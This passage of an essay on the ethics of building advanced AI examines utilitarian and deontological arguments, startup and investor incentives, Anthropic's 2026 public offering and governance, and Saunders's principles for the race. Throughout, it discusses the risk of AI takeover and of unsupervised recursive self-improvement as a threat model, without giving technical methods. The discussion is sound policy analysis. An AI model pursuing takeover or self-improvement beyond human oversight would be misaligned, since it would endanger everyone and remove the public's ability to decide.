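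But the acronym groups people who disagree about the most important decision, whether to build AI. Yudkowsky, like many transhumanists, hopes for a future full of strange new minds, and he wants governments to stop the race. Accelerationists with similar hopes want to speed it up. If these hopes are compatible with both positions, they cannot by themselves explain why the laboratories are building AI.

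Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports a different complaint, that effective altruism's preoccupation with speculative dangers distracts from discrimination, privacy and labor rights. The two early studies that Häggström cites give some reason to doubt this. The complaint also conflicts with the criticism from Hendrycks, who quotes Torres with approval but fears that effective altruists worry too little about human extinction.

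### Three separate charges

The criticisms of utilitarians at AI companies amount to three logically independent claims: that total utilitarianism is false, that its followers misapply it, and that a small minority is using its own morality to decide for everyone.

Hendrycks rejects utilitarianism as false mainly because he finds its conclusions appalling. Besides the replacement of humanity, he objects that utilitarians struggle to justify caring more for their own children than for other people's, and mentions the doctor Paul Farmer, who thought that loving his daughter more than other children was a failure of empathy. A commenter on *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's* replies that an unwelcome conclusion does not refute a theory, since slave owners would also have disliked the impartial conclusion that they should free their slaves. This is a good reason to be careful with our intuitions.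 But the slave owners' intuitions served their own interests at other people's expense, while the belief that humanity should survive is about as widely shared as any moral belief.

Shulman and Bostrom point out that rejecting utilitarianism would not make the problem of digital minds go away. Suppose a country gives everyone an equal basic income, and digital minds with the same moral status as people can copy themselves in minutes. Unless the country treats digital minds unequally or restricts their reproduction, each payment will soon be too small for a person to live on. Equal votes raise the same difficulty, so anyone who believes in equality and democracy faces the problem, even if they are not a utilitarian.

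Hendrycks's alternative is Eigenism, which weights each person's concern for others by how closely they are connected. Under this view, parents may put their own children first, and humanity may put itself before AIs while still giving them some consideration. Forum commenters doubt that Eigenism matches common sense as well as he claims. One says a table in the Eigenism paper gives the family dog about 75% of the moral weight of all strangers from different cultures combined.

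Eigenism may also fail to protect people from replacement. Shulman and Bostrom noted in 2020 that favouring those closest to us would not exclude digital minds that worked as our advisers and assistants, because we might have closer ties to them than to people on the other side of the world. Critch thinks romantic relationships with AI could make some people accept humanity's end. And if Eigenism simply adds up its weighted concerns, enough digital minds could still outweigh people. Ten trillion digital minds that each counted a thousandth as much as a human stranger would together count as much as ten billion strangers.

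The charge that utilitarians misapply their theory can be right even if the theory is true. A utilitarian makes a mistake by utilitarian standards if they join a laboratory because of the vast future at stake without seriously asking whether joining raises the risk of losing it. So does one who expects an unaligned AI to fill the universe with joy. This is probably the most useful of the three charges for the decision to build, because someone at a laboratory could accept it without giving up any moral belief. But it is hard to prove, since it depends on the same estimates of risk that nobody has been able to check.

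The charge that a minority is deciding for everyone would hold even if total utilitarianism were true and its followers applied it perfectly. Hendrycks says it would be profoundly undemocratic to let a worldview that most of the public rejects guide a technology that could end humanity. Opponents of slavery were once a minority too, but they had to persuade other people, whereas a few hundred employees who build a superintelligence would not.

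The same complaint applies to accelerationists, to executives who want to live for centuries, and to anyone who would train AIs to follow Eigenism without asking the public. To some extent, it also applies to those who want a halt. As Bostrom points out, old, sick and poor people have more to gain from an early superintelligence than young and comfortable people do, so a halt would also impose harm on some people that they might not choose. This is a reason to settle the matter publicly, whichever way the decision goes.

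Hendrycks suggests that the government could block utilitarian influence once AI can do most AI research and companies depend less on particular people. By then recursive self-improvement would be close or already under way, which is late to start addressing who is in charge. The government would also have to judge researchers by their philosophy. It would be simpler and fairer to forbid the conduct he fears, such as releasing a powerful AI in defiance of a democratic decision, whatever the motive.

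## Startup culture and the decision to build

Someone can fear AI and want the best outcome for everyone without thinking of founding an AI company. Critics of the building strategy trace that idea to Silicon Valley, where founders learn to answer a problem by starting a company, to act before they are sure, to expect the leader to take most of the market, and to trust their own team over established institutions. These habits suit software companies, whose failures mostly cost investors money. Critics object that founders applied the same habits to a technology they thought could kill everyone.

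### How founders reason

In February 2015 Sam Altman, then president of Y Combinator, a firm that funds and trains startups, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Three months later he emailed Elon Musk that he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

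Altman then suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI", according to Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. He thought it could attract many of the top 50 or so researchers. A nonprofit would hold the technology on the world's behalf, but the staff would get startup-like pay. In another email that year, he proposed a small team under five leaders, including himself and Musk, according to The Decoder's *A 2015 email from Sam Altman to Elon Musk*.

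The first email contains almost all of the replacement argument, eight years before Anthropic published its own version. But Altman didn't explain why a new laboratory would be safer than Google, or consider whether Google would speed up in response.

Altman later advised ambitious people to believe strongly in themselves, writing in *How To Be Successful* (2019) that the most successful people he knew did so "almost to the point of delusion". Reid Hoffman, an early OpenAI donor who later sat on its board, co-wrote a 2018 book recommending "blitzscaling", which means putting speed ahead of efficiency under uncertainty.

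Peter Thiel, another early backer, taught founders to aim for a monopoly. In a 2023 pitch to investors, which TechCrunch obtained, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". Amodei hopes that Anthropic can become "the pre-eminent company" and, in words quoted by Mint, "pull the ecosystem along with us". That also depends on a lasting lead. So far no company has one, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models were roughly level in November 2026.

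The founders also distrusted one another. Musk feared that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind could create an "AGI dictatorship", according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. In 2017 his OpenAI co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever told Musk they did not want a structure that would let him become a dictator. These fears were reasonable and could have led to a demand for outside authority over every laboratory. Altman did publicly ask governments in 2015 to regulate superhuman AI, but he and Musk founded OpenAI that December without waiting for governments to act.

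In *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao compares the leading AI companies to colonial empires, which took land and labour in the name of a civilising mission. Each empire could claim to be the good one that had to outdo a bad one. Philip Ball argues in *Prospect* that the industry has promoted a myth of super-smart men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and has presented technical progress as a law of nature. Someone who believes both ideas will conclude that AI is coming whatever anyone does, and that they are the right person to build it.

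This account fits some founders better than others. Altman and Musk had spent years starting and funding companies, whereas Amodei trained as a biophysicist and had never founded one before Anthropic. A founder's temperament does not make the argument for building false, but it matters most in judgments that there is no evidence to correct, such as a new laboratory's chance of leading and how much safer it would be than its rivals. Nobody can measure either, and a very self-confident founder is likely to overestimate both.

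### Bets that can ruin everyone

Venture capital funds invest in many young companies, expecting most to fail and a few to earn enough to cover the losses. Paul Graham, who co-founded Y Combinator, wrote in 2012 that two companies, Dropbox and Airbnb, made up about three quarters of the total value of the companies Y Combinator had funded.

Suppose a fund makes 100 independent bets of $1 million, each with a 10% chance of returning $30 million and a 90% chance of returning nothing. On average, ten bets succeed and return $300 million, three times the amount invested. The chance that every bet fails is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%. Four successes are enough for a profit, so the fund has only about a 0.8% chance of losing money. Its managers can sensibly encourage founders to take risks that would be foolish for a family with all its savings in one company.

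This works because the fund is ruined only if all 100 bets fail, so making more bets makes it safer. More attempts to build AI make a takeover more likely, because one failure is enough to cause it.

The losses also fall on different people. A fund's investors agreed to the risk and can lose only what they put in. Most of the people an AI takeover would harm have no shares in a laboratory and no say in what it builds.

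Share prices do little to correct this, because nobody could collect on a bet that everyone dies. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz remarks that if AI kills everyone, the company's shares and bonds will perform identically. Suppose a faster plan would make a company worth 20% more if all goes well, but would raise the risk of extinction from 10% to 12%. If a share is worth 1 when the slower plan goes well and 0 when everyone dies, the faster plan raises its expected value from 0.90 to 0.88 × 1.2 = 1.056, a gain of 17%. A shareholder who cared only about money would vote for the faster plan, although it adds more than 160 million expected deaths.

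Defenders of building can reply that their rivals are already risking everyone's lives, so founding a careful laboratory is more like buying insurance than making a venture bet. But then its founders need evidence that it lowers the total risk, and a large possible payoff is not a substitute for that evidence.

They can also reply that speed and responsibility go together. In 2020 drug companies developed COVID-19 vaccines in under a year, partly because the US government risked money by paying for manufacturing before anyone knew which vaccines would work. The main safety check stayed in place, because the companies still ran trials with tens of thousands of volunteers and regulators judged the results.

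A laboratory could move just as fast on security or testing. OpenAI has long argued that releasing models early lets people find faults while the systems are still weak, which is good advice for mistakes people can fix. The vaccine makers, however, could not decide for themselves that their product was safe enough to sell. Amodei wants US law to give the government a similar power to block AI models, but the government still lacked that power at the end of 2026.

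### The most optimistic group decides

Even if most potential founders judge the risk correctly, the few who misjudge it can decide the outcome for everyone. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016).

Suppose five well-meaning groups could each start a project that would do harm, and each has an independent 20% chance of wrongly judging the project worthwhile. The chance that all five hold back is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so there is a 67% chance that at least one goes ahead, even though each group is right four times out of five. With ten groups, the chance is 89%.

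The group that goes ahead is also likely to be badly wrong. If the errors in the groups' estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, the most optimistic of five estimates will on average be about 12 points too high. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

Founding an AI laboratory selects for optimism, because most of the people who could have started one but thought it would make AI more dangerous chose not to. Resignations can have the same effect on the staff. When someone like Coxon leaves, the people who remain are on average a little more hopeful about the company, even if nobody has changed their mind.

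Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that people in this position should give weight to what the others think before acting alone. If the five groups acted only when at least three favoured the project, the chance of the harmful project going ahead would fall from 67% to about 6%. Altman did ask for a second opinion in 2015, but he asked Musk, who soon became his co-founder. A better test would have been to ask several people who could have started a laboratory but had chosen not to.

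The 67% figure depends on the groups making their mistakes independently. People in AI read the same essays and often know one another, so they may all make the same mistake. If all five always did, the chance of a harmful project would be only 20%, but a vote would no longer reduce it. Letting any one of the five veto a project creates the opposite danger. If each had a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a good project, they would block it 67% of the time.

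The curse is a stronger objection to the earliest laboratories than to Anthropic, whose founders could not have prevented a race by staying at OpenAI. It will apply again, though, if several laboratories have to decide whether their AI is safe enough to improve itself without supervision, because the least cautious laboratory could decide for everybody.

### How the money narrows the choices

OpenAI's founders announced it as a nonprofit with no need to make a financial return. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk told them to announce $1 billion to avoid sounding "hopeless" beside Google and Facebook. According to Fortune (2024), he later wrote, "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." OpenAI says the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

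In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm and took a $1 billion investment from Microsoft. It capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their money, and any profit beyond that would go to the nonprofit. It dropped the cap in 2025, when investors wanted ordinary shares.

A laboratory that takes investors' money needs products to earn a return for them. Customers can easily switch to a better model, so the products need to be at or near the frontier. The next frontier model usually costs more than the last, so the laboratory has to go back to investors, who will fund it only if they expect growth. Slowing down therefore gets harder and harder, even if everyone involved still cares about safety.

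Defenders answer that charity could never have paid for frontier research. OpenAI received roughly $135 million in donations. Anthropic spent nearly $9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article "Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity" (2026). At that rate, $135 million would have lasted less than three days. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks OpenAI could have stayed at the frontier on donations, but it does not show that people worried about AI had to be at the frontier, since that sum would have paid for a lot of research on smaller models, or for work on treaties.

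Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its public offering on 19 November 2026, beating the $75 billion record that SpaceX had set in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Private share sales to other companies brought the total to over $107 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The company's value briefly passed $2 trillion that day. It closed at about $1.3 trillion, or $1.8 trillion including shares promised but not yet issued, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

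Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. But it has also signed contracts for chips and data centres, most of which it cannot cancel. The Los Angeles Times estimates their total value at roughly $500 billion, and Mowshowitz at about $800 billion. Even the lower figure, spread evenly over ten years, is $50 billion a year, more than the $35 billion Anthropic brought in during the twelve months to September. Revenue in the third quarter alone was $16.8 billion, so the company can pay if it keeps its customers. Many have no long-term contract and can leave at any time.

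Some of this money will go to rivals that train their own frontier models. Anthropic owes $114.5 billion to Google and $120.5 billion to SpaceX's AI subsidiary, which makes the Grok models. If one reason for Anthropic to lead is that its competitors are less careful, it is odd for the company to help pay for their data centres. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) lists Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among the companies that bought shares privately. These three also sell chips or computing power, which gives them a second reason to want Anthropic to keep growing.

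Still, Anthropic has enough cash to survive a pause of six months or a year. By the end of June it had raised $141 billion and still held about $131 billion. That would cover computing bills of $50 billion a year for more than two and a half years with no revenue, ignoring other costs and the money from the share sale. The shareholders would probably lose a lot of money, and some of the staff might leave, but a company worried about extinction could choose to accept those losses.

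According to Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the document that describes the company to investors, Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does. He also thinks its core business plan is recursive self-improvement, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. If he is right, people who bought the shares were betting on recursive self-improvement, the process that made Coxon resign.

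OpenAI is under similar pressure. It expects to list its shares as early as 2027 and was reportedly seeking money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Two sources told Reuters that OpenAI had hurried to get commitments from investors before Anthropic's listing, so the two companies were competing for capital as well as to build better models.

### Who can overrule the shareholders

Anthropic's founders have tried to protect the company from some of this pressure. It is a public benefit corporation, which means that its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), that purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The company warns investors that this could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, according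 to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*

Power over the company is split between several kinds of share:

| Who holds the shares | What they control |
|---|---|
| Public investors (Class A) | At most 49.9% of general votes |
| The seven founders (one Class F share) | 50.1% of general votes |
| The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one Class T share) | The election of most of the board |
| Other employees (Class E) | Votes on a few special matters |

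Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. This arrangement ends about three years after fewer than three founders remain at the company. Until then, shareholders cannot take control, however far the share price falls. The founders would therefore be freer to pause than the heads of most listed companies.

But these arrangements give the founders as much freedom to race as to pause. The Trust is the main check on them, and its members have no financial stake in the company. It cannot dismiss Amodei directly, but it can replace the directors who could. Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and thinks it looks good for corporate governance but not for AI safety. According to the Los Angeles Times, it is unclear what would happen if the trustees decided that the founders were no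 longer devoted to safety.

OpenAI's history suggests that a company's staff can matter more than its board's legal powers. In a November 2015 email that OpenAI has published, Altman told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity. Eight years later the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. Many of them were about to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, so they had a financial motive as well as loyalty to him.

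Anthropic's staff have far more at stake. D'Ancona calculates that at the first trade on 19 November, the average employee's wealth was $59 million and about 600 people besides the founders had more than $100 million each. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares and employees 50%. At the opening price, these pledges and the company's own contributions came to about $390 billion for good causes.

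These pledges are good evidence that the founders want more than personal wealth, although each would still keep around $4 billion. But the pledges don't remove the financial pressure to keep building. If the share price halved, charities could lose almost $200 billion, and a founder who cares about what that money could do might be even more reluctant to pause than one who only wanted to be rich.

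### Is the talk of danger a sales pitch?

Zeteo reports a widespread suspicion that AI companies cynically forecast doom to assure investors of AI's power before selling shares. The same article accuses people like Hubinger of "capitalist nihilism" for continuing to build something they think could kill everyone. Unlike the first charge, this one assumes that the fear is sincere. The article leaves open whether the laboratories are committing fraud, building an extinction machine, or both.

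Alexander distinguishes three versions of the claim that AI safety is a corporate plot. The companies' supposed aim is to advertise how capable their products are, to distract people from present harms such as plagiarism and water use, or to persuade governments to ban all but a few large companies. He thinks all three versions are clearly false and would be incredibly dumb as plots.

His best evidence is the timing. Amodei discussed the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity in a 62-page debate with Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he did not work in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies neglect safety. Altman's 2015 blog post also came before he had an AI company.

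Other people have given up money or jobs to give the same warnings. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak about the danger. Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Yann LeCun, who runs an AI company worth $3 billion, says he isn't worried. He shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning.

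Anthropic's prospectus gives little support to the idea that warnings of AI doom are meant to sell shares. Its nearly 100 pages of risks include a warning that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to society". But companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and Mowshowitz complains that the document mentions this one only briefly and plays it down. If the warnings were meant to attract investors, the company would probably emphasize them more there.

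Alexander's evidence shows that the fear came before the money, but it does not rule out that the money has had an effect since. Thompson (2026), in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, observes that most of the people who sign letters calling for a slowdown go straight back to building more powerful AI. He imagines a future species concluding that they were "poisoned by the conviction that they had no choice". A founder can sincerely believe there is no choice and still believe it more firmly because it is profitable.

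Alexander repeats a story from the New Yorker that shows how commercial goals can crowd out a sincere worry. In 2017 Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley suggested that OpenAI might avert a catastrophic arms race by building a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with an international body similar to NATO. Hedley recalls that Brockman did not see how this would help the company beat its competitors and kept asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?"

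The claim that companies want regulation to shut out competitors is easier to test than a claim about their private beliefs, because outsiders can work out whom each proposed law would burden. A licence that only the largest companies could afford would fit the claim. Amodei's proposal for a compulsory wait before a company uses a new model for AI research fits it poorly, because the wait would mainly slow the leading companies, including his own.

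## Whether building is wrong even if it lowers the risk

A company with honest motives and correct estimates can still do something wrong. Suppose a careful laboratory would lower the total risk of an AI takeover by joining the race. Consequentialists, who judge acts only by their consequences, would have little reason to object. But most people also accept moral constraints, rules against certain acts that hold even when breaking them would have better results. Few people would let a surgeon kill one healthy patient to save five others with the organs. "Do not build the AI that takes over the world" might be a rule of this kind.

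### George the chemist

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar choice in 1973. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry, is in poor health and cannot find work. His wife supports the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he opposes such weapons. The older man replies that if George refuses, the job will go to someone with no such scruples, who will probably advance the research faster. He admits that this is partly why he wants George to have it.

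Williams thought a utilitarian would have to say that George should obviously take the job. He objected that this leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do. If only outcomes matter, George is as responsible for the keener man's research, which he could have slowed by taking the job, as he would be for his own. Williams called this "negative responsibility". It lets other people's plans dictate what George does with his life, since he would be free to refuse if the other candidate were less keen.

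Opposition to such weapons may be one of the commitments George has built his life around. Williams thought it absurd to expect him to drop it whenever a calculation of the consequences goes against it. Dropping it would cut him off from his own convictions, and Williams called the demand an attack on his integrity, meaning his wholeness as a person.

Williams did not think this settles every case. In his other example, Jim, a traveller in South America, comes upon soldiers about to shoot twenty villagers. The captain offers to free nineteen of them if Jim shoots one himself. Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should shoot, though not obviously so, and wrong about George.

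The integrity objection may not apply to everyone who follows the building strategy. George opposes the weapons themselves, whereas Amodei wants powerful AI to exist and thinks people can build it safely. A researcher whose deepest commitment is to preventing extinction might even feel that refusing to join a laboratory would betray that commitment if joining would help. So Williams explains well why someone may refuse to work at a laboratory, but less well why everyone must refuse. He also noticed that the villagers have no interest in Jim's integrity, and people at risk from AI might have no interest in a researcher's.

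### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

Jonathan Glover replied to Williams in a 1975 essay, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". He begins with a scientist who works on chemical weapons and says, correctly, that somebody else would do it if he didn't. Glover points out that this excuse would cover almost anything, since one can always find somebody to work as a hired killer or run a gas chamber. But he thinks the excuse is hard to refute, especially for a consequentialist.

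One version of the excuse is that each person's contribution is too small to matter. Glover answers with a story about 100 armed bandits who raid a village where 100 people are eating lunch. Each bandit takes one villager's plate of 100 beans. The next week the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes one bean from every plate instead, which still gives him 100 beans. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, but they all go hungry again. Glover concludes that where a harm is a matter of degree, each person is responsible for a share of it, however small.

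A takeover is all-or-nothing, but its probability is a matter of degree, so the same reasoning can apply to the risk. Suppose the 5,000 employees of a laboratory together raise the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. That is 80 million expected deaths, or 16,000 per employee. If the laboratory instead lowers the risk by a point, each employee can claim a similar share of the credit.

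This does not answer the claim that a replacement would do exactly the same work. Critics often respond by asking what would happen if everybody reasoned that way. Glover rejects this response, drawing on the philosopher David Lyons, who argued that the question has to describe the act fully. The full question is what would happen if every qualified scientist took such a job whenever an equally qualified one would otherwise take it, and the answer is that nothing would change. Asking the question without considering what others are doing can lead to disastrous choices, such as a country disarming when its enemies will not.

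Glover finds more promise in side effects. The scientist could do something useful elsewhere, while the rival might not. Refusing on principle makes the work slightly less respectable and lets the scientist campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Taking the job to do it slowly would require constant deceit, which tends to spread to the rest of a person's life. Small acts can also start spirals, as when each person who stops buying a currency makes others trust it less.

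But he admits that side effects will not always favour refusing. They may favour taking the job if the scientist is unknown and has a large family to feed. According to Pomona College's lecture notes on the essay, *Making No Difference* (2021), Glover thinks an act that really makes no difference is not wrong.

Side effects are probably larger in AI than in his example, as the reaction to Coxon's resignation suggests. Few later resignations will get as much attention, but the assumption that one researcher's refusal changes nothing is clearly too strong.

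Glover also considers whether it would be better to keep the "no difference" argument secret, because people who knew it would use it to excuse terrible behaviour. It is too late for that in AI, because Anthropic has published its version. A much less careful company can copy the argument more easily than it can become as careful as Anthropic.

### Why not break the rule once?

A moral constraint seems paradoxical when breaking it once would prevent several worse breaches. If killing is terrible, it seems odd to forbid one killing that would prevent five others. Similarly, if building an AI that takes over is the worst thing anyone could do, it seems odd to forbid a laboratory from taking a 5% chance of building one when this lowers the total risk of a takeover from 20% to 15%.

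Defenders of constraints usually answer that "do not kill" gives each person the separate aim of not being a killer. It does not tell people to minimize the number of killings. On this reading, the rule limits each person's own acts. That removes the contradiction, but it doesn't explain why anyone should care more about not being a killer than about the victims.

Another answer is that the healthy patient is not a supply of organs for other people, and a rule that let surgeons use him that way would make everyone less secure against being used. This better explains why the surgeon must not kill, but it applies poorly to the laboratory. The patient loses his life to save five strangers. If a laboratory lowers the total risk from 20% to 15%, everyone's own chance of living through a century without a takeover rises, and nobody can be identified in advance as the person it sacrificed.

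If the careful laboratory's system kills everyone and its rivals' systems would have been harmless, the victims might have a complaint against the laboratory, because they would have lived had it not built its system. But a person who crashes on the safer of two roads could make the same complaint against whoever recommended that road, even though the recommendation was reasonable.

The remaining answer is that people are bad at recognising when an exception is justified. A rule with no exceptions stops the many who wrongly think theirs is a special case, though it also stops the few who are right. Someone who thinks only consequences matter can accept this answer. It also gives the strongest support for a rule against building, because a laboratory has so little evidence about whether it lowers the risk.

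### What would a deontological bar forbid?

Writers on AI safety call moral constraints "deontological bars", after deontology, or ethics based on rules and duties. In *What Deontological Bars?*, Scott Alexander describes a dispute in which each camp suspects the other of crossing one. Supporters of a pause fear that it is wrong to help a company whose product has an 80% chance of ending the world, even if its rival's product has a 90% chance. Somebody ran a Twitter poll asking people whether they would become concentration camp guards if they expected to be only 90% as brutal as the average guard.

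People who work with the companies have doubts about mass activism. To win elections, campaigners may have to ally with both Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders, accept help from people who simply dislike having a data centre nearby, and chant slogans they know are crude. They also have limited control over who turns up, and a few may be violent.

Alexander looks for a test for which acts are forbidden. He first considers the rule that people should act only as they would want everybody to act. This forbids assassinating elected leaders, but it would also require Ukraine to abolish its army. He then considers a rule against being the first to break a norm that generally works. This lets Ukraine defend itself, but it would also let him spread misinformation on his blog for a good cause, since other people already do.

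Alexander settles on a rule against doing what would be bad if everyone did it, unless the norm against it has broken down so badly that following it means cooperating while an enemy does not. Under this rule, Ukraine may keep its army, but he may not mislead his readers, because other bloggers' lies are not aimed at him and don't doom him to lose. He admits the line is vague, since he cannot say how many subscribers he would have to lose to dishonest rivals before he would be justified in copying them.

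On this basis he thinks neither camp is crossing a bar. Many companies are already building AI with hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, so a norm against supporting them has broken down. Campaigners can say the same about any norm against mass politics. But he notices that his reasoning about the companies would also permit taking the job as a slightly less brutal guard, and he has found no satisfying way to avoid that conclusion.

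His final test may work a little better than he thinks. Someone who turns down the guard's job does not lose to an enemy by refusing, so the exception would not cover them. A laboratory that stays out of the race can at least say that its rivals' AI endangers it. But that AI endangers everybody, so any company that wanted to build could claim the exception. Each company that did so would weaken the norm further and give the next one a better excuse.

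*Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs*, a reply to Alexander, argues that he overlooks what the actor believes. Nobody would object to supporting an AI company that only helped puppies. People object when they think a company has a real chance of causing extinction, so the bar should apply only to someone who believes the company poses that risk. Likewise, a person who says something false breaks a rule against lying only if they know it is false. The reply concludes that critics who think a company's staff are mistaken about the danger should say so instead of accusing them of crossing a bar.

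This would excuse researchers who sincerely think the danger is imaginary, but not Hubinger, who thinks it is real, unless the bar concerns only the risk that his own employer adds. It also gives developers an incentive to avoid thinking about the danger, since they could then escape the bar. A recklessness test like the one in Sobel's bill would remove much of that incentive.

A commenter objected that rules exist to override people's judgement, so they must bind even people who think it is a mistake to follow them. Another thought that "thou shalt not kill" is useful because it is short, and that a community cannot coordinate around a version full of exceptions. The author replied that nobody takes the commandment literally, since people drive cars, which might kill someone, without thinking they are breaking it.

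### Putting everyone at risk

Imposing a risk of harm is different from causing harm. Drivers, for example, risk killing people without trying to. No laboratory is trying to kill anyone either, so comparisons with murder are unfair in one respect. But if a laboratory expects its own systems to have a 5% chance of killing eight billion people, that is 400 million expected deaths, a risk far greater than that of driving.

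In late 2025, two commenters on Mikhail Samin's critique of Anthropic disagreed about whether building dangerous AI is wrong even if it lowers the risk. One of them, who helps run the forum where the critique appeared, argued that "don't build a doomsday machine" is as simple a rule as "don't murder" and that it still applies when other people break it. If several people are planning to murder Bob, the commenter argued, it is still wrong to try to murder him first in a way that is slightly less likely to succeed.

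The other commenter answered that a surgeon may perform a dangerous operation on someone with a deadly illness. The operation adds a new way for the patient to die but lowers the overall chance of death, and a laboratory that builds dangerous AI might likewise lower the overall risk to humanity. He argued only that no rule should exclude such plans in advance, not that Anthropic was carrying one out. He would consider a developer highly reckless if it alone could cause extinction, because it could then bring the risk to zero by stopping.

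The first commenter replied that surgeons need the patient's consent. An operation on an unwilling person is wrong even if it would probably help.

That seems the best objection to the surgical comparison. Doctors may operate on an unconscious patient in an emergency on the assumption that the patient would agree, but a government could ask the public. Laboratories could explain the risk to legislators and seek permission before training a system they think might take over.

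Consent cannot mean that every person must agree, or one refusal could block a vaccine programme or a new road. Societies usually handle shared risks through elected governments and regulators, who can impose a risk on people who voted against it. Their approval would give a laboratory much better authority to build than its own estimate of the risk, though one country's government could not consent for the rest of the world.

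People can prefer a 15% risk to a 20% one without agreeing that a laboratory should build, because they might prefer a third option in which nobody builds and the risk is 5%. If five laboratories each justify their own risk by pointing to the other four, together they create a danger that the public never agreed to.

Lowering the overall risk therefore helps make a laboratory's conduct permissible, but only if the laboratory has honestly tried to make the third option available. The second commenter made a similar point about nuclear weapons. He opposes giving them up unilaterally, but wants countries to promise not to use them first and to pursue disarmament together.

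His opponent thought that treating AGI as inevitable concedes too much. A general who says that war is inevitable and only its length is uncertain will never accept responsibility for starting one.

### Rules for people who may be wrong

In *Principles for the AGI Race*, William Saunders tries to turn this kind of caution into practical rules. He wrote the essay in 2024, after resigning from OpenAI, where he had worked on alignment for three years. He asks what he would have done as a nuclear physicist in the 1940s. He suspects he might have joined the Manhattan Project to stop Hitler from getting the bomb first, then watched in horror as the United States used it on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He hopes he would have acted like Joseph Rotblat, who resigned once it was clear that Germany would not build a bomb.

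Saunders thinks that choosing the act that seems to have the best consequences fails when a person's beliefs about the world are wrong, or when money and colleagues have distorted them. He wants rules that would still be good if he were mistaken.

His second principle forbids imposing significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit. Benefits 1.1 times as large as the harms would not be enough. Benefits ten times as large might be, if the people deciding were confident they had not made a tenfold error. He also says independent reviewers should check the reasoning. He thinks even a one-in-1,000 chance of doom would probably have been too high for the first atomic test.

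The laboratory that lowers the total risk from 20% to 15% would fail this test. It removes 10 percentage points of risk from its rivals' systems and adds 5 from its own, so it removes only twice as much risk as it adds. If its systems are twice as dangerous as it thinks, the total is back at 20%. To reach a ratio of ten, it would have to add only 1 point while removing 10.

Saunders also ranks kinds of evidence that an AI system is safe. A mathematical proof would be best, but he thinks it is impossible for AI. Next he lists a well-understood theory, a safety argument that scientists broadly accept, and extensive tests that fail to find dangerous abilities. When the risk is catastrophic, he considers it unacceptable to find a dangerous behaviour and patch it without understanding it. He ranks a general feeling that the system is probably fine last.

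Several of his other principles concern racing. A developer in a race should write down when it would stop, keep checking how close its rivals really are, and seriously try alternatives such as negotiation. He thinks a laboratory could stop without sending everyone home, by keeping its models at a fixed level of ability and working on making them more reliable. Decisions that put others at risk should be made with the broadest legitimate authority possible, and should never be left to people who stand to gain a great deal of money or power.

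Saunders thought OpenAI broke most of these principles. While it was drafting its safety framework, a senior executive asked staff whether they couldn't imagine wanting to release a system that posed a critical risk. Saunders and others objected, and OpenAI agreed not to release such systems unless it could first reduce the risk. But the chief executive still had the final say. Saunders also criticised Anthropic for persuading California's legislators to remove a proposed oversight body from SB 1047, an AI safety bill. Anthropic had said that companies sceptical of catastrophic risk could decline to guard against it at their own peril. Saunders answered that they would be endangering other people too.

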